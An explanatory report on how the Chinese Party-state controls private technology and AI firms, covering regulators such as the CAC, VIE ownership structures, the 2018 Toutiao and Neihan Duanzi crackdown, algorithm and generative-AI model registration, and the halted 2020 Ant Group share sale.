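# How the Chinese Party-state keeps technology and AI firms subordinate

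## The Party-state, private technology firms and the sources of leverage

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 and directs its government, courts and armed forces. It permits private business, and private companies built most of the country's consumer internet: Alibaba in online retail, Tencent in messaging and games, and ByteDance in short video. Private companies also train many of the country's leading AI models, including Alibaba's Qwen and those of DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund. Between 2018 and 2026 the authorities shut down products, stopped share sales, fined companies, took small shareholdings with special rights and kept some engineers from travelling. Observers disagree about how much freedom this leaves the firms. Some scholars describe a "party-state capitalism" in which the line between state and private business has largely disappeared.

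### How the Party directs the government

China has parallel Party and government hierarchies that extend down to small towns, a system usually called the "Party-state". At every level the Party leader outranks the government leader, so a provincial Party secretary is senior to the governor and a city's Party secretary is senior to the mayor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). The seven men on the Politburo Standing Committee, led by General Secretary Xi Jinping, sit at the top of the Party and also hold the main state offices. Li Qiang, the Party's second-ranking official, is also premier and heads the State Council, China's cabinet.

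Control over careers holds the Party and state hierarchies together. The Party's Organization Department assigns people to posts in both, and its discipline commission investigates members for corruption and other offences. Another Party commission oversees the courts, prosecutors and police, so a company that sued a regulator would have its case heard by a court under Party oversight.

Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (2024) also requires the State Council, China's cabinet, to uphold the leadership of the Party's Central Committee and carry out its decisions and plans. The original 1982 law contained no such duty, as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2024), a US government body, pointed out. The Party uses central commissions for matters that cut across ministries. Xinhua, the official news agency,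 describes them in *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025) as a way to strengthen centralised leadership. The Party has never published a full list of them, but an unofficial one, reproduced in the Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*, has ten entries, including one that deals with cyberspace.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), that commission's executive office, is the regulator that technology firms deal with most often. It began in 2011 as an internet office inside the propaganda system. It is now a single office with both a Party name and a state name, and it sits under the Central Committee, outside the State Council's system, as DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explains. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its authority from online content to cybersecurity,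 personal information and the transfer of data abroad. Yet it does not publish its budget, its internal structure or the annual disclosure report required of administrative agencies. A firm under CAC investigation may therefore struggle to learn which rule it broke, or whether it is dealing with a government agency or with the Party.

Other bodies hold other permissions:

| Body | What it controls | What a technology firm needs from it |
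|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, data security, generative AI services | Registration of a public chatbot; clearance to send important data abroad |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, review of investments and chip imports | Registration of foreign loans longer than a year |
| State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Competition and consumer law | Approval of mergers; a clean antitrust record |
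| Ministry of Commerce | Foreign trade and investment, export controls | Permission to transfer controlled technology abroad |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Telecommunications and industrial policy | A licence to run a commercial internet service |
| People's Bank of China, the central bank | Payments, money and credit records | A payment licence |
| China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) | Share offerings at home and abroad | Acceptance of its plan to list |

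These agencies compete. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how the CAC dominated AI policy from 2020 to 2022 and how the NDRC, which is responsible for economic growth, gained influence once the economy weakened. When "the state" acts in a dispute, it may be one agency pushing ahead of the others.

### Founders, foreign money and the variable interest entity

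Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in many industries, including telecommunications services, a category that covers most commercial websites. Early internet companies still wanted foreign venture capital. The web portal Sina used a variable interest entity (VIE) structure to get around the restrictions when it listed on Nasdaq in 2000. Other companies copied this arrangement, which is still sometimes called the "Sina structure", according to XBMA's *Variable Interest Entity (VIE) Structure for Foreign Investment in the PRC*. By 2012, more than a hundred companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, had used it to list offshore, according to the lawyers Zeng and Bai (2012).

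The variable interest entity, or VIE, works like this:

1. The founders set up a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands. Foreign investors buy shares in this company, and this is the one that lists in New York or Hong Kong.
2. The holding company owns a subsidiary in China. Because the subsidiary has a foreign owner, it cannot hold the restricted licences.
3. A separate Chinese company, the VIE, holds the licences. Its owners are Chinese citizens, typically the founder or senior managers.
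4. Contracts bind the VIE to the subsidiary. In the version that Alibaba (2026) describes in its annual report, the subsidiary lends money to the VIE's owners, who pledge their shares as security, sign over their votes and grant options over the VIE's capital. The VIE then pays substantially all its profit to the subsidiary as service fees.

Investors thus get the income and a form of control, but do not own the business that holds the licences. *The Alibaba IPO and How Chinese Companies Bypass Foreign Investment Restrictions* (Beddor, 2014) called the practice a game of legal cat and mouse.

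Alibaba's main VIEs brought in about 12% of the group's outside revenue in the year to March 2026, or 120 billion of 1,024 billion yuan. Losing them would cost Alibaba far more than that revenue, because they hold licences and approvals that the business cannot do without.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance took foreign money, but their founders and managers kept control. A partnership made up largely of Alibaba's managers can nominate a majority of the board, and shareholders can remove that right only with 95% of the votes cast. Tencent's largest shareholder has long been the South African group Naspers, which left the founders to run the company. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, kept control while American funds bought large stakes. Shareholders could do little to overrule these founders and managers, but the Chinese state had many ways to do so, starting with the offshore structure.

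No Chinese court has tested Alibaba's contracts, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned American investors that VIE contracts are enforceable only in China. Alibaba says that if the authorities decided the arrangement broke the rules on foreign investment, they could revoke licences, block websites or order a restructuring, and its shares could become worthless. A 2015 draft law would have treated a VIE under foreign control as a foreign-invested company. The law passed in 2019 dropped that wording but kept a catch-all clause under which VIEs could still be treated this way. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) reported that the securities regulator began accepting listing applications in 2023 from VIE firms that complied with the relevant rules. This is perhaps the closest the structure has come to official recognition.

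An outright ban would hurt every firm that uses the structure, so it is poorly suited to putting pressure on any one of them. The South China Morning Post judged a ban unlikely for as long as China needs foreign capital. Keeping new firms out does less damage. In June 2026, Li's *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (2026) described companies unwinding their offshore structures under tighter scrutiny of foreign capital. ("Red-chip" firms are registered abroad and do business in China; many use VIEs.) AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026) cited unnamed people who said the securities regulator told some law firms in November that it would not approve such companies' plans to list outside the mainland. Officials tightened control by becoming less tolerant of these arrangements, without having to change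 the law.

### Leverage and its four sources

Leverage here means the ability to change a firm's conduct by controlling something the firm or its owners need: licences, chips, capital, markets or personal liberty. An independent power centre is an organisation that can defy the state on a matter the state cares about and survive. Ignoring a rule that nobody enforces is not defiance, and neither is persuading the state to change one. In 2023, for example, Baidu and other firms quietly lobbied against a draft rule requiring all AI training data and output to be true and accurate. They influenced the CAC, which softened the rule but could have refused.

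Chinese officials draw on leverage of four kinds.

The most visible source of leverage is punishment, which includes fines, investigations, suspensions and arrests. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fined the ride-hailing company Didi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Other firms learn from a case like this, but the lesson may be vague because they cannot read the full reasons.

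Ownership and personnel give the Party-state leverage inside firms. During the campaign against internet firms that began in late 2020, state entities acquired seats on some of their boards. A state director hears of plans before they become public and may be able to stop them without a fine or announcement.

The Party-state can gain leverage over firms by controlling inputs they depend on, without placing an official inside the company. Almost all internet access in China runs through state-owned telecommunications operators under the industry ministry's control, and state-owned gateways are the only route to the internet abroad. Alibaba lists this dependence among its business risks. An online retailer can change its payment provider or its warehouses, but it cannot switch to another national network. Advanced chips and the data centres that house them may become a similar source of leverage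 over AI developers.

By controlling exit, the Party-state can stop firms from escaping its other forms of leverage. Without limits on exit, a founder facing a fine or a chip shortage could move the team to Singapore. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. Companies face similar controls under rules in force since 1 June 2026, which let the authorities review capital, technology and staff that cross the border, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026).

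An instrument can belong to more than one of these kinds. A licence, for example, is an input when a firm applies for it, but the regulator can also revoke it as punishment.

### Obedience and subordination

A technology firm is lastingly subordinate to the Party-state when it takes the state's wishes into account before anyone states them and no longer has the means to refuse. Deleting an app on command is obedience, but it does not show that the firm will still comply after time has passed and the stakes have risen.

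A company may comply with the Party-state because it is afraid, because it agrees, or because the matter is too small to fight over. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because the company's conduct looks the same in each case. Compliance is more informative when the firm had to give up something it badly wanted. But a firm that gave up a share sale might still refuse to give up its most valuable technology. No Chinese company has yet faced that choice while holding AI powerful enough to defeat or escape the state's coercion.

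### Why the Party fears these firms and why it needs them

The Party-state has an obvious reason to worry about these firms' wealth. Alibaba took in about US$148 billion in its last financial year, and a firm that rich can buy media, political allies and a following. Large platforms also hold records of what people buy, where they travel and whom they pay, often in more detail than any ministry has.

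Control of information affects the Party more directly. Hundreds of millions of people came to get their news and entertainment from recommendation algorithms, which could replace officially approved top stories with whatever each user was likely to click on. The Carnegie paper treats this as a main reason for the CAC's 2022 rules on algorithms. The newest concern is technical capability, because an AI developer may know how to do things that the state cannot. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, lists conditions that might push Beijing to harsher measures and puts first a laboratory becoming indispensable while resisting official guidance.

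Even then, the same article argues, officials would probably start with tighter licences, controlled access to computing power and direct instructions, and resort to formal seizure only if these failed. It attributes this to a "paradox of control". The state can compel cooperation, but frontier AI also needs gifted engineers, open research networks, paying customers and room to experiment, and a laboratory under state orders might lose all of these to its competitors. The wider economy also needs the firms. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and over the same period officials loosened their approach to AI companies.

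The Carnegie paper finds a cycle in Chinese technology policy. When China's leaders feel technologically weak, they use technology for growth, and when they feel strong, they reassert control. The pattern fits the years from 2017 to 2024 well enough, but it is less reliable as a forecast because those years include only three policy shifts. The paper's two drivers also diverged in 2025, when DeepSeek's success had restored confidence but the economy remained weak.

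### Five questions for each case

The cases differ in size, period and industry. The same five questions make them comparable.

1. What did the state want? Agencies publish legal reasons, while their motives usually have to be inferred, and two agencies may have wanted different things.
2. Which instrument did it use? Often there were several, and the one that made the headlines may not have done the work.
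3. How fast did it work? The clock runs from the first order or warning to the firm's change of conduct. Private warnings that never came to light can make an instrument look quicker than it was.
4. What could the firm have done in return? It might have sued, lobbied, appealed to its users, withdrawn a service or moved abroad. If it had no good reply, the state's position was strong. If it had one and left it unused, fear or calculation must explain why.
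5. What did it cost, and whom? Fines and lost market value fall on the firm and its shareholders. Lost investment, departing talent and slower growth fall on the state as well, and they limit how often it can afford to use the same instrument again.

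## ByteDance in 2018 and the control of recommendation algorithms

ByteDance started in 2012 with Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), which gathered articles and videos from other outlets, and Neihan Duanzi ("In-Depth Joke"), where users posted jokes and clips. Software chose what each Toutiao reader saw, and by 2016 Toutiao was China's most popular news app. In April 2018 regulators blocked new downloads of Toutiao for three weeks and permanently closed Neihan Duanzi. Both orders took effect almost at once, but supervising the recommendation software was harder, and the authorities have been writing rules for it ever since.

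### How a feed replaced the editor

A recommendation algorithm picks and orders items for each user. Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app for China, described its own in a 2022 regulatory filing, which Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* translated. It works roughly like this:

1. The app records what a user clicks, watches, likes, shares and rejects, along with device and location data.
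2. A model trained on these records estimates how likely the user is to interact with each item in a pool of candidates.
3. The system sorts the items by that estimate, spreads them out for variety and applies what the filing calls "intervention".
4. The user's response feeds back into the model and changes the next batch.

In its simplest form, such a ranking rests on a score:

score = (a × chance of a click) + (b × chance of a like) + (c × chance of a share)

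The model estimates the chances, and the company sets the weights a, b and c. If only clicks count, and a reader has a 30% chance of opening a celebrity story and a 2% chance of opening a report on a Politburo meeting, the celebrity story ranks first. Staff can delete the celebrity story or pin the Politburo report to the top of the screen, which reverses the order without changing the formula. Engineers can also change the formula itself by adding points for anything from an official outlet.

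ByteDance had a commercial reason not to change how it ranked content. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told investors in 2017 that viewership fell steeply whenever internal tests showed users current affairs or science, according to Meng and Dai in *China's king of titillating content Jinri Toutiao issues apology*.

Since 1949, the Party had largely decided which news stories were prominent. Private media and websites weakened that power, but officials could always find the person who had chosen to feature a story. Sheehan (2024) argues in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that Toutiao replaced that person with an algorithm. State media could be on the app and still reach few people. One user told Laskai, in *Arguing with Robots*, that the app's biggest appeal was that it filtered out the "brainwashing media".

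In a December 2016 interview with the business magazine *Caijing*, Zhang said that Toutiao was not a media company, needed no editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied that month in an editorial that did not name the app, arguing that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days over vulgar content, "information cocoons" that shut out other views, and copyright.

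### From the first summons to the apology

In December 2017 the Beijing branch of the CAC, the internet regulator, summoned Toutiao's managers. It rebuked them for spreading vulgar content and for running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its default "Society" channel with one called "New Era", after a slogan of Xi Jinping's. Regulators spoke to executives again in January, and the company hired 2,000 editors, China Daily reported. On 29 March state television accused the app of carrying illegal medical advertisements. Events then moved quickly:

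- Wednesday 4 April: the broadcasting regulator said it had told Toutiao and Kuaishou, a rival video app, to remove "vulgar, violent, obscene and harmful" material. They also had to stop registering new users, cut uploads and review everything they broadcast.
- Monday 9 April: Android app stores, including those of Huawei and Xiaomi, removed Toutiao and three competing news apps on official orders. Toutiao's suspension was for three weeks. Apple's Chinese store still offered all four when Caixin Global's *Four News Apps Removed Amid Tightening Content Crackdown* (2018) appeared the next day.
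- Tuesday 10 April: the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi permanently. The notice, in a translation by Global Voices' *No Laughing Matter* (2018), cited "vulgar and banal content" and strong objections from internet users. Douyin switched off comments and livestreams.
- Wednesday 11 April: Zhang posted an apology at about four in the morning. Later that day Toutiao shut five channels, among them "beautiful women" and "jokes", according to Sixth Tone.

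Estimates of Toutiao's daily users at the time range from 95 million to more than 120 million. Mo (2018) reported in *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* that Neihan Duanzi had 17 million users. So the authorities permanently closed the smaller product and only suspended the one the company depended on. Sheehan attributes the download ban to the CAC and the permanent closure to the broadcasting regulator, which he suggests did not want to be outdone.

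In his letter, which the China Media Project translated, Zhang accepted all responsibility. He blamed the company's failings on a weak grasp of the "four consciousnesses", a Xi-era formula for political loyalty, and on too much faith in technology. The China Media Project likened the letter to a *jiantao*, the self-criticism that people in political trouble write for those in power. Zhang promised more Party-building among staff, an increase in content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000, and a stronger editor-in-chief system, although he had said sixteen months earlier that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief.

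The apology came less than a day after the closure order and about four months after the December summons. In those months, the new channel and the 2,000 editors had not satisfied anyone. ByteDance made concessions in response to press criticism and private talks, but it submitted fully only when it began to lose products.

The company had supporters it could have called on, but Zhang did not appeal to them in his letter. *Neihan duanzi shuttered for vulgarity* (Ho, 2018) described how the app's users spoke to each other in coded phrases and kept up ties offline. After the closure, they left more than 10,000 messages on a dormant Toutiao account on the social network Weibo. Officials may have disliked how well organised the users were more than they disliked the jokes, though the notice mentioned only content. Later in 2018, the CAC began to require security assessments from online services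 with a "capacity for social mobilization".

### What "correcting" the algorithm meant

In the letter, Zhang promised to correct deficiencies in "algorithmic and machine review", but most of the remedies relied on people. Toutiao had already deleted 10,318 videos and banned 4,864 accounts that week. Zhang also promised a blacklist of banned users, according to BloombergQuint's *China Freezes Out Tencent, Toutiao Apps as Crackdown Widens* (2018). A former employee's later account, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2022), described automated filters that scanned images and transcribed speech, then passed suspect items to one of thousands of human moderators.

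Reviewers remove items before or after the recommendation algorithm ranks them. The state also limits the sources the algorithm can draw on. Under rules that took effect in 2022, a platform that recommends news needs a permit and may carry news only from organisations the state approves.

Zhang's promise to give wider distribution to "authoritative media", a term for Party-controlled outlets, bore more directly on the ranking, but he did not say in the letter how large the boost would be or how engineers would apply it. Kuaishou said more directly that it would change its algorithms to recommend only content that complied with the law and social norms. Toutiao largely kept its old design. In October 2019, TechNode (2019) described an executive editor who checked that content met regulations, while algorithms continued to fill the feed.

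### From one firm to standing rules

Punishing one company restrains others only while they remain afraid. In December 2019 the CAC issued a broad regulation on online content that told all platforms to use their algorithms to promote "positive" information. A year later the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms on its list of subjects for legislation. The CAC and three ministries then issued the *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which have been in force since 1 March 2022.

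These provisions turned much of what Zhang had promised into a duty for every platform. Companies must be able to manually intervene in lists of "hot topics" and "top searches" so that the items they promote follow "mainstream value orientations". Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations, and platforms added buttons for doing so. The Carnegie Endowment judged other clauses, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy", too vague to enforce. The provisions also protect delivery workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Drafters added this clause after a magazine exposé in 2020 caused a public outcry.

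The provisions also created the algorithm registry. Any provider whose algorithm has "public opinion properties" or can mobilise people must file details with the CAC. The first thirty entries appeared in August 2022. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) lists 5,822 entries as of November 2025, including 33 from Tencent, 23 from ByteDance and two from DeepSeek. Generative AI made up nearly 88% of the entries.

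On paper, China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend this system by requiring a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 rules. In practice, officials built a second procedure alongside the first, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI model registration |
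|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within ten working days of launch, under the 2022 text | Before public launch |
| What the developer submits | Company and product details; a description of up to 200 characters; whether inputs include biometric or identity data; a security self-assessment | A security self-assessment; the service agreement; data-labelling rules; a list of blocked keywords; a set of test questions |
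| What officials do | Process the documents, largely as a formality | Test the model through accounts that the developer opens for them, sometimes over several rounds |
| What the public sees | A short, non-technical summary | A list of models that have passed |

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many firms merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan argues that regulators run the process like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The evidence in Bit Wise supports Sheehan's view for public chatbots and image generators, which officials can keep offline. Even the simpler filing now works partly like a licence, because some app stores require a registration number before they list an app.

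The number of models that officials reject is unknown, because the CAC publishes only successful registrations, and developers whose models fall short adjust them and try again. The CAC had registered 190 models by August 2024. The Chinese outlet 36kr counted 305 models in May 2024, about 45% of them registered, but 60 of the 305 came from research institutions that may never have wanted to launch a public service.

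A draft standard from October 2023 required developers to keep objectionable material below 4% of each training dataset and to ensure that more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts were acceptable. A national standard on the same subject took effect in 2025 and is now the working benchmark.

### What officials can learn from a filing

The registry's public entries reveal very little, although when the first ones appeared, headlines said that China's internet giants had handed over their algorithms. Weibo's filing, for example, gives a formula for its "hot search" list that an outsider could have guessed: search, discussion and sharing popularity are added together and multiplied by an interaction rate.

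The CAC receives more information about algorithms than it publishes. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found fields in the registry's user manual for the datasets behind each model, but no sign that officials get the code or direct access to the algorithm. Pekingnology noticed that companies could leave the dataset fields blank. The manual doesn't show the pages on "algorithm strategy" and risk prevention, so those may require more detail, and companies could have shown officials their code in private. But there is no public evidence that they routinely do so.

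Officials might struggle to understand the code anyway. At one meeting with the CAC, ByteDance employees had to use "a mix of metaphors and simplified language". Pi and colleagues, who studied the system's design but could not watch officials at work, doubt that the authorities can fully verify the technical material they now receive.

The CAC learns from the filings which systems exist, how many people use them and what data they take in. Each company must also submit the identity papers of an employee responsible for the algorithm. Officials therefore have a named person to blame for a story's prominence, which they lacked with Toutiao's feed.

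Testing tells officials more about the behaviour of a chatbot than about that of a recommendation algorithm. An observer told Fortune (2021) that checking a recommendation algorithm was nothing like a car safety test, where "you can literally run a car into the wall". Officials can do something close to that with a chatbot by using a test account to ask it forbidden questions and reading the answers. This shows them how the model responds to the questions they thought of, but not how it works.

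### Did control reach the algorithm?

The controls mostly covered what entered the recommendation pool, what appeared at the top of the page and who answered for mistakes, rather than the algorithm itself. Four years after Zhang's apology, Douyin's 2022 filing described a system still based on users' predicted interest, which it estimated from clicks, viewing time and likes. The system also included "intervention" and some deliberate variety. In November 2024 the CAC opened another campaign against "information cocoons", according to Semafor's *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies' use of algorithms* (2024). The *People's Daily* site had used the same phrase in 2017. Douyin responded to the campaign with a tool that lets users see and adjust their preferences, according to Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*.

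Controlling what the feed shows may be enough for the Party. If banned material disappears and official news stays on top, officials have little reason to care how the system ranks entertainment videos. They have also sought insight into the company from within, through a 1% stake that a state entity later took in a ByteDance unit. But controlling outputs depends on someone noticing the bad ones, which is hard when every user sees a different feed.

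ByteDance prospered under these terms. Osawa and Zhang reported in *What China's Online Media Crackdown Means for Toutiao's Owner* that it was worth about $30 billion in the week of the closures. It later became the first private company with a valuation of $100 billion. Qu and Shen reported in *Controlling hearts and minds* that Toutiao had 148 million daily users in July 2021, who spent an average of 87 minutes a day on it. Douyin and TikTok, its version for other countries, also grew enormously, so ByteDance's valuation is a poor measure of how much the new controls hurt Toutiao. ByteDance had to pay for 4,000 more reviewers and lost one popular app. The state gave up almost nothing, so it could easily use the same methods again.

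## The halted Ant Group share sale

Ant Group runs Alipay, a payment app with more than a billion users. Alipay began in 2004 as a way to pay safely on Alibaba's shopping sites, and Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma, still controlled Ant in 2020. That autumn Ant was about to sell about US$35 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest stock market debut ever. On 24 October, Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing ten days later, on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start.

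### The speech at the Bund Summit

Ma spoke on Saturday 24 October at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai with senior regulators and bankers in the audience. Ant had set the price of its shares the night before. According to the translation in Interconnected's *Jack Ma Bund Finance Summit Speech*, he began by admitting he had been torn about whether to speak.

Ma then criticised the Basel Accords, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. He compared them to a seniors' club and said they suited Europe's old and complicated financial system, while China's problem was that it hardly had a financial system yet. He said Chinese regulators were very good at forbidding things but much worse at watching how a business developed, and that nobody could run an airport the way they ran a railway station. He said the banks had a "pawnshop mentality"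 because they lent against collateral when they could have used data to judge borrowers. He cited Xi Jinping twice in support. He finished by saying that if inclusive finance was a mistake, Ant would go on making it "again and again".

Ma had a commercial interest in this argument, since Ant would face Basel-style capital standards if regulators began to treat it as a bank. Two days later the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin Global published a reply titled *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020).

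### From the summons to the suspension

*How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020) gives the fullest account of what followed, based on interviews with about a dozen anonymous officials, executives and investors. People close to Ma had urged him to soften the speech, but he had refused. The speech infuriated several senior regulators. The general office of the State Council compiled a report on the public's reaction and sent it to senior leaders, including Xi. Regulators also wrote reports, including one on how Ant's credit products encouraged poor and young people to run up debt. Top leaders then asked for a thorough investigation of Ant's business, and Vice Premier Liu He, Xi's economic adviser, sent written instructions.

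Ant publicly went ahead with the sale, issuing its Hong Kong prospectus on 27 October and taking applications there until the 30th. Individual investors placed orders worth about US$2.8 trillion for the Shanghai shares, according to *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020).

On Monday 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives, Eric Jing and Simon Hu. China Daily's *Ant Group's IPO suspended* lists the four as the central bank, the banking and insurance regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration. The regulators told Ma that financial stability and protecting traditional lenders would now come before wider access to credit, according to Tudor-Ackroyd's *How an avalanche of rules buried Ant Group's US$39.5 billion stock sale*, which appeared in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. The same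 day, the banking regulator and the central bank published draft rules for online lenders.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing on Tuesday evening. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) gave two grounds: regulators had interviewed Ant's controller and executives, and Ant had reported a change in the regulatory environment. The exchange said that Ant therefore "may no longer meet" the conditions for listing or the disclosure rules. Regulators had themselves created both grounds only the day before. The exchange did not accuse Ant of breaking any rule or mention the speech.

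The exchange did have a real argument about investor protection, because people had ordered shares based on a prospectus in which lending fees were a large source of income, and new rules could shrink those fees. Ant also froze the Hong Kong half of the sale, and on 5 November it announced refunds. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) described that announcement as a responsible decision made by the company itself.

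A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally decided to stop the sale. The newspaper relied on unnamed Chinese officials, and neither Ant nor the State Council's information office responded immediately (Reuters, 2020). The report fits the account by Zhai and colleagues, in which material about the speech reached Xi, but the two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people.

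### How Ant lent other people's money

Ant offered consumers two main kinds of credit inside Alipay. Huabei worked like a credit card, with up to 40 days free of interest and an average debt of about 2,000 yuan. Jiebei provided larger short-term loans. Most users paid interest of about 0.04% a day or less, or roughly 15% a year at most. About 500 million people borrowed in the year to June 2020.

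Ant Group set out the procedure in its prospectus:

1. A user asks for credit, and Ant's models score the user on spending, assets, debts and repayment history.
2. Ant recommends the user to a partner bank and passes on the scores with a suggested credit limit.
3. The bank makes its own assessment and accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion.
4. When the user draws on the credit, the bank supplies the money.
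5. Ant monitors the loan, handles collection and charges the bank a "technology service fee", which is a share of the interest.

Ant also lent directly through two small-loan companies, but it sold most of these loans to investors by packaging them into tradable securities, a process called securitisation. At the end of June 2020, consumers owed 1,732 billion yuan on credit arranged through Ant. About 100 partner banks, some trust companies and the buyers of the securities held 98% of this debt, and Ant held the other 2%.

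Lending brought in close to 40% of Ant's revenue in the first half of 2020 and tied up little of its own money. A bank has to back its loans with shareholders' capital, which absorbs the first losses. Ant instead earned fees on loans that others funded, and those funders bore most of the losses if borrowers failed to pay.

### What a 30% share would have required

Under the draft rules, an online lender had to supply at least 30% of any loan that it funded jointly with a bank. Rounding Ant's consumer loans to 1.7 trillion yuan gives this comparison:

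| Ant's share | Ant supplies | Banks and investors supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 billion yuan | 1,666 billion yuan |
| 30% | 510 billion yuan | 1,190 billion yuan |

Ant would have had to provide another 476 billion yuan, fourteen times what it already had in the loans. In May 2020, during the pandemic, about 3% of the consumer balance was more than 30 days overdue. If all of that had turned into losses, the total would have been 51 billion yuan. Ant would have borne about 1 billion of it if it had funded 2% of the loans, and about 15 billion if it had funded 30%.

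The 510 billion is a ceiling, however, because the 30% applied only to joint loans. It did not clearly cover loans that a bank funded entirely, or loans that Ant made alone and then securitised. In its prospectus Ant mentioned only "a small co-lending arrangement" with its partner banks. Gulf Today's *China issues rules to regulate online micro lending business* (2020) cites a central bank figure that also points to a lower number. All Chinese banks together held 1.43 trillion yuan of consumer loans that came to them through technology firms. Even if every one of those had been a joint loan with Ant, the 30% share would have been about 430 billion, assuming the central bank counted loans the way Ant did. The true requirement depended on how regulators chose to define a joint loan, which made Ant's shares very hard for investors to price on 3 November.

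Ant could have borrowed most of this money. The draft let an online lender borrow up to the value of its net assets from banks and shareholders, and up to four times that value through bonds and securitisation, so one yuan of its own could fund six yuan of loans. At that ratio, 510 billion yuan of loans required about 85 billion of capital, and Ant was about to raise about 230 billion from the share sale. It could therefore probably have met the rule. But it would have looked much more like a bank, and investors pay less for a bank's profits than for a technology company's.

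Other clauses required a lender working across provincial borders to get special approval and have 5 billion yuan of registered capital. It could lend a person no more than 300,000 yuan or a third of average annual income, whichever was lower. These limits affected the whole industry of about 250 licensed firms. Caixin Global's *Only Four of China's Hundreds of Online Microlenders Meet New Requirements* (2020) reported that Tencent's lender had only half the required capital.

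But the rules were still a draft and not yet binding when the exchange cited a changed regulatory environment. The public could comment until 2 December, and lenders working across provinces would then have had three years to comply.

### Why Ant gave in

About five years earlier, the central bank tried to regulate Ant's payment and wealth-management business. According to Zhai and colleagues, Ma failed to reach agreement with the bank's officials and lobbied the central government instead, and the central bank dropped its plans. Ant denies that he bypassed anyone. If the account is right, Ant's freedom depended on the goodwill of more senior officials, and it had no protection once they turned against it.

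Ant had also tried to give the state an interest in its success. The national pension fund, the sovereign wealth fund and the largest state insurers all held shares and stood to profit from the listing. Partly to please the leadership, Ma chose Shanghai's STAR Market, which officials had created at Xi's request as a rival to Nasdaq. Listing there also allowed a Chinese exchange to halt the sale with a one-page notice. In stopping the sale, the leadership accepted the loss of a prestigious listing for its new market and a large profit for the state's own funds.

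After the suspension, Ant promised to "embrace" regulation. It could hardly have turned to the public for support, because much of the social media reaction to Ma's speech was hostile. It also could not move abroad, because its customers, licences and partner banks were in China.

### From technology company to supervised lender

On 26 December 2020 the central bank ordered Ant to "rectify" its business. According to the encyclopedia article *Ant Group*, the bank accused the company of poor governance, defiance of compliance requirements and regulatory arbitrage (exploiting gaps between sets of rules). In April 2021 Ant applied to become a financial holding company. The central bank supervises such companies as a whole, including their capital and major shareholders, so Ant could no longer present itself as a technology supplier to the banks.

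Ant also had to separate Huabei and Jiebei from Alipay's other financial services, as *Ant Financial*, another encyclopedia article, describes. It moved consumer lending towards a new licensed company, founded in June 2021, in which it holds 50%. Caixin Global's *Ant Consumer Finance Taps Into Bond Market With 275 Million Debut Issue* (2025) reported that this company was selling 2 billion yuan of bonds to expand its lending. From January 2022 platforms had to supply at least 30% of the loans they made with commercial banks, according to Pinsent Masons' *China tightens online lending rules*. The central figure in the 2020 draft had become binding on Ant's competitors too. (The authorities also wanted Ant's credit records, a separate dispute.)

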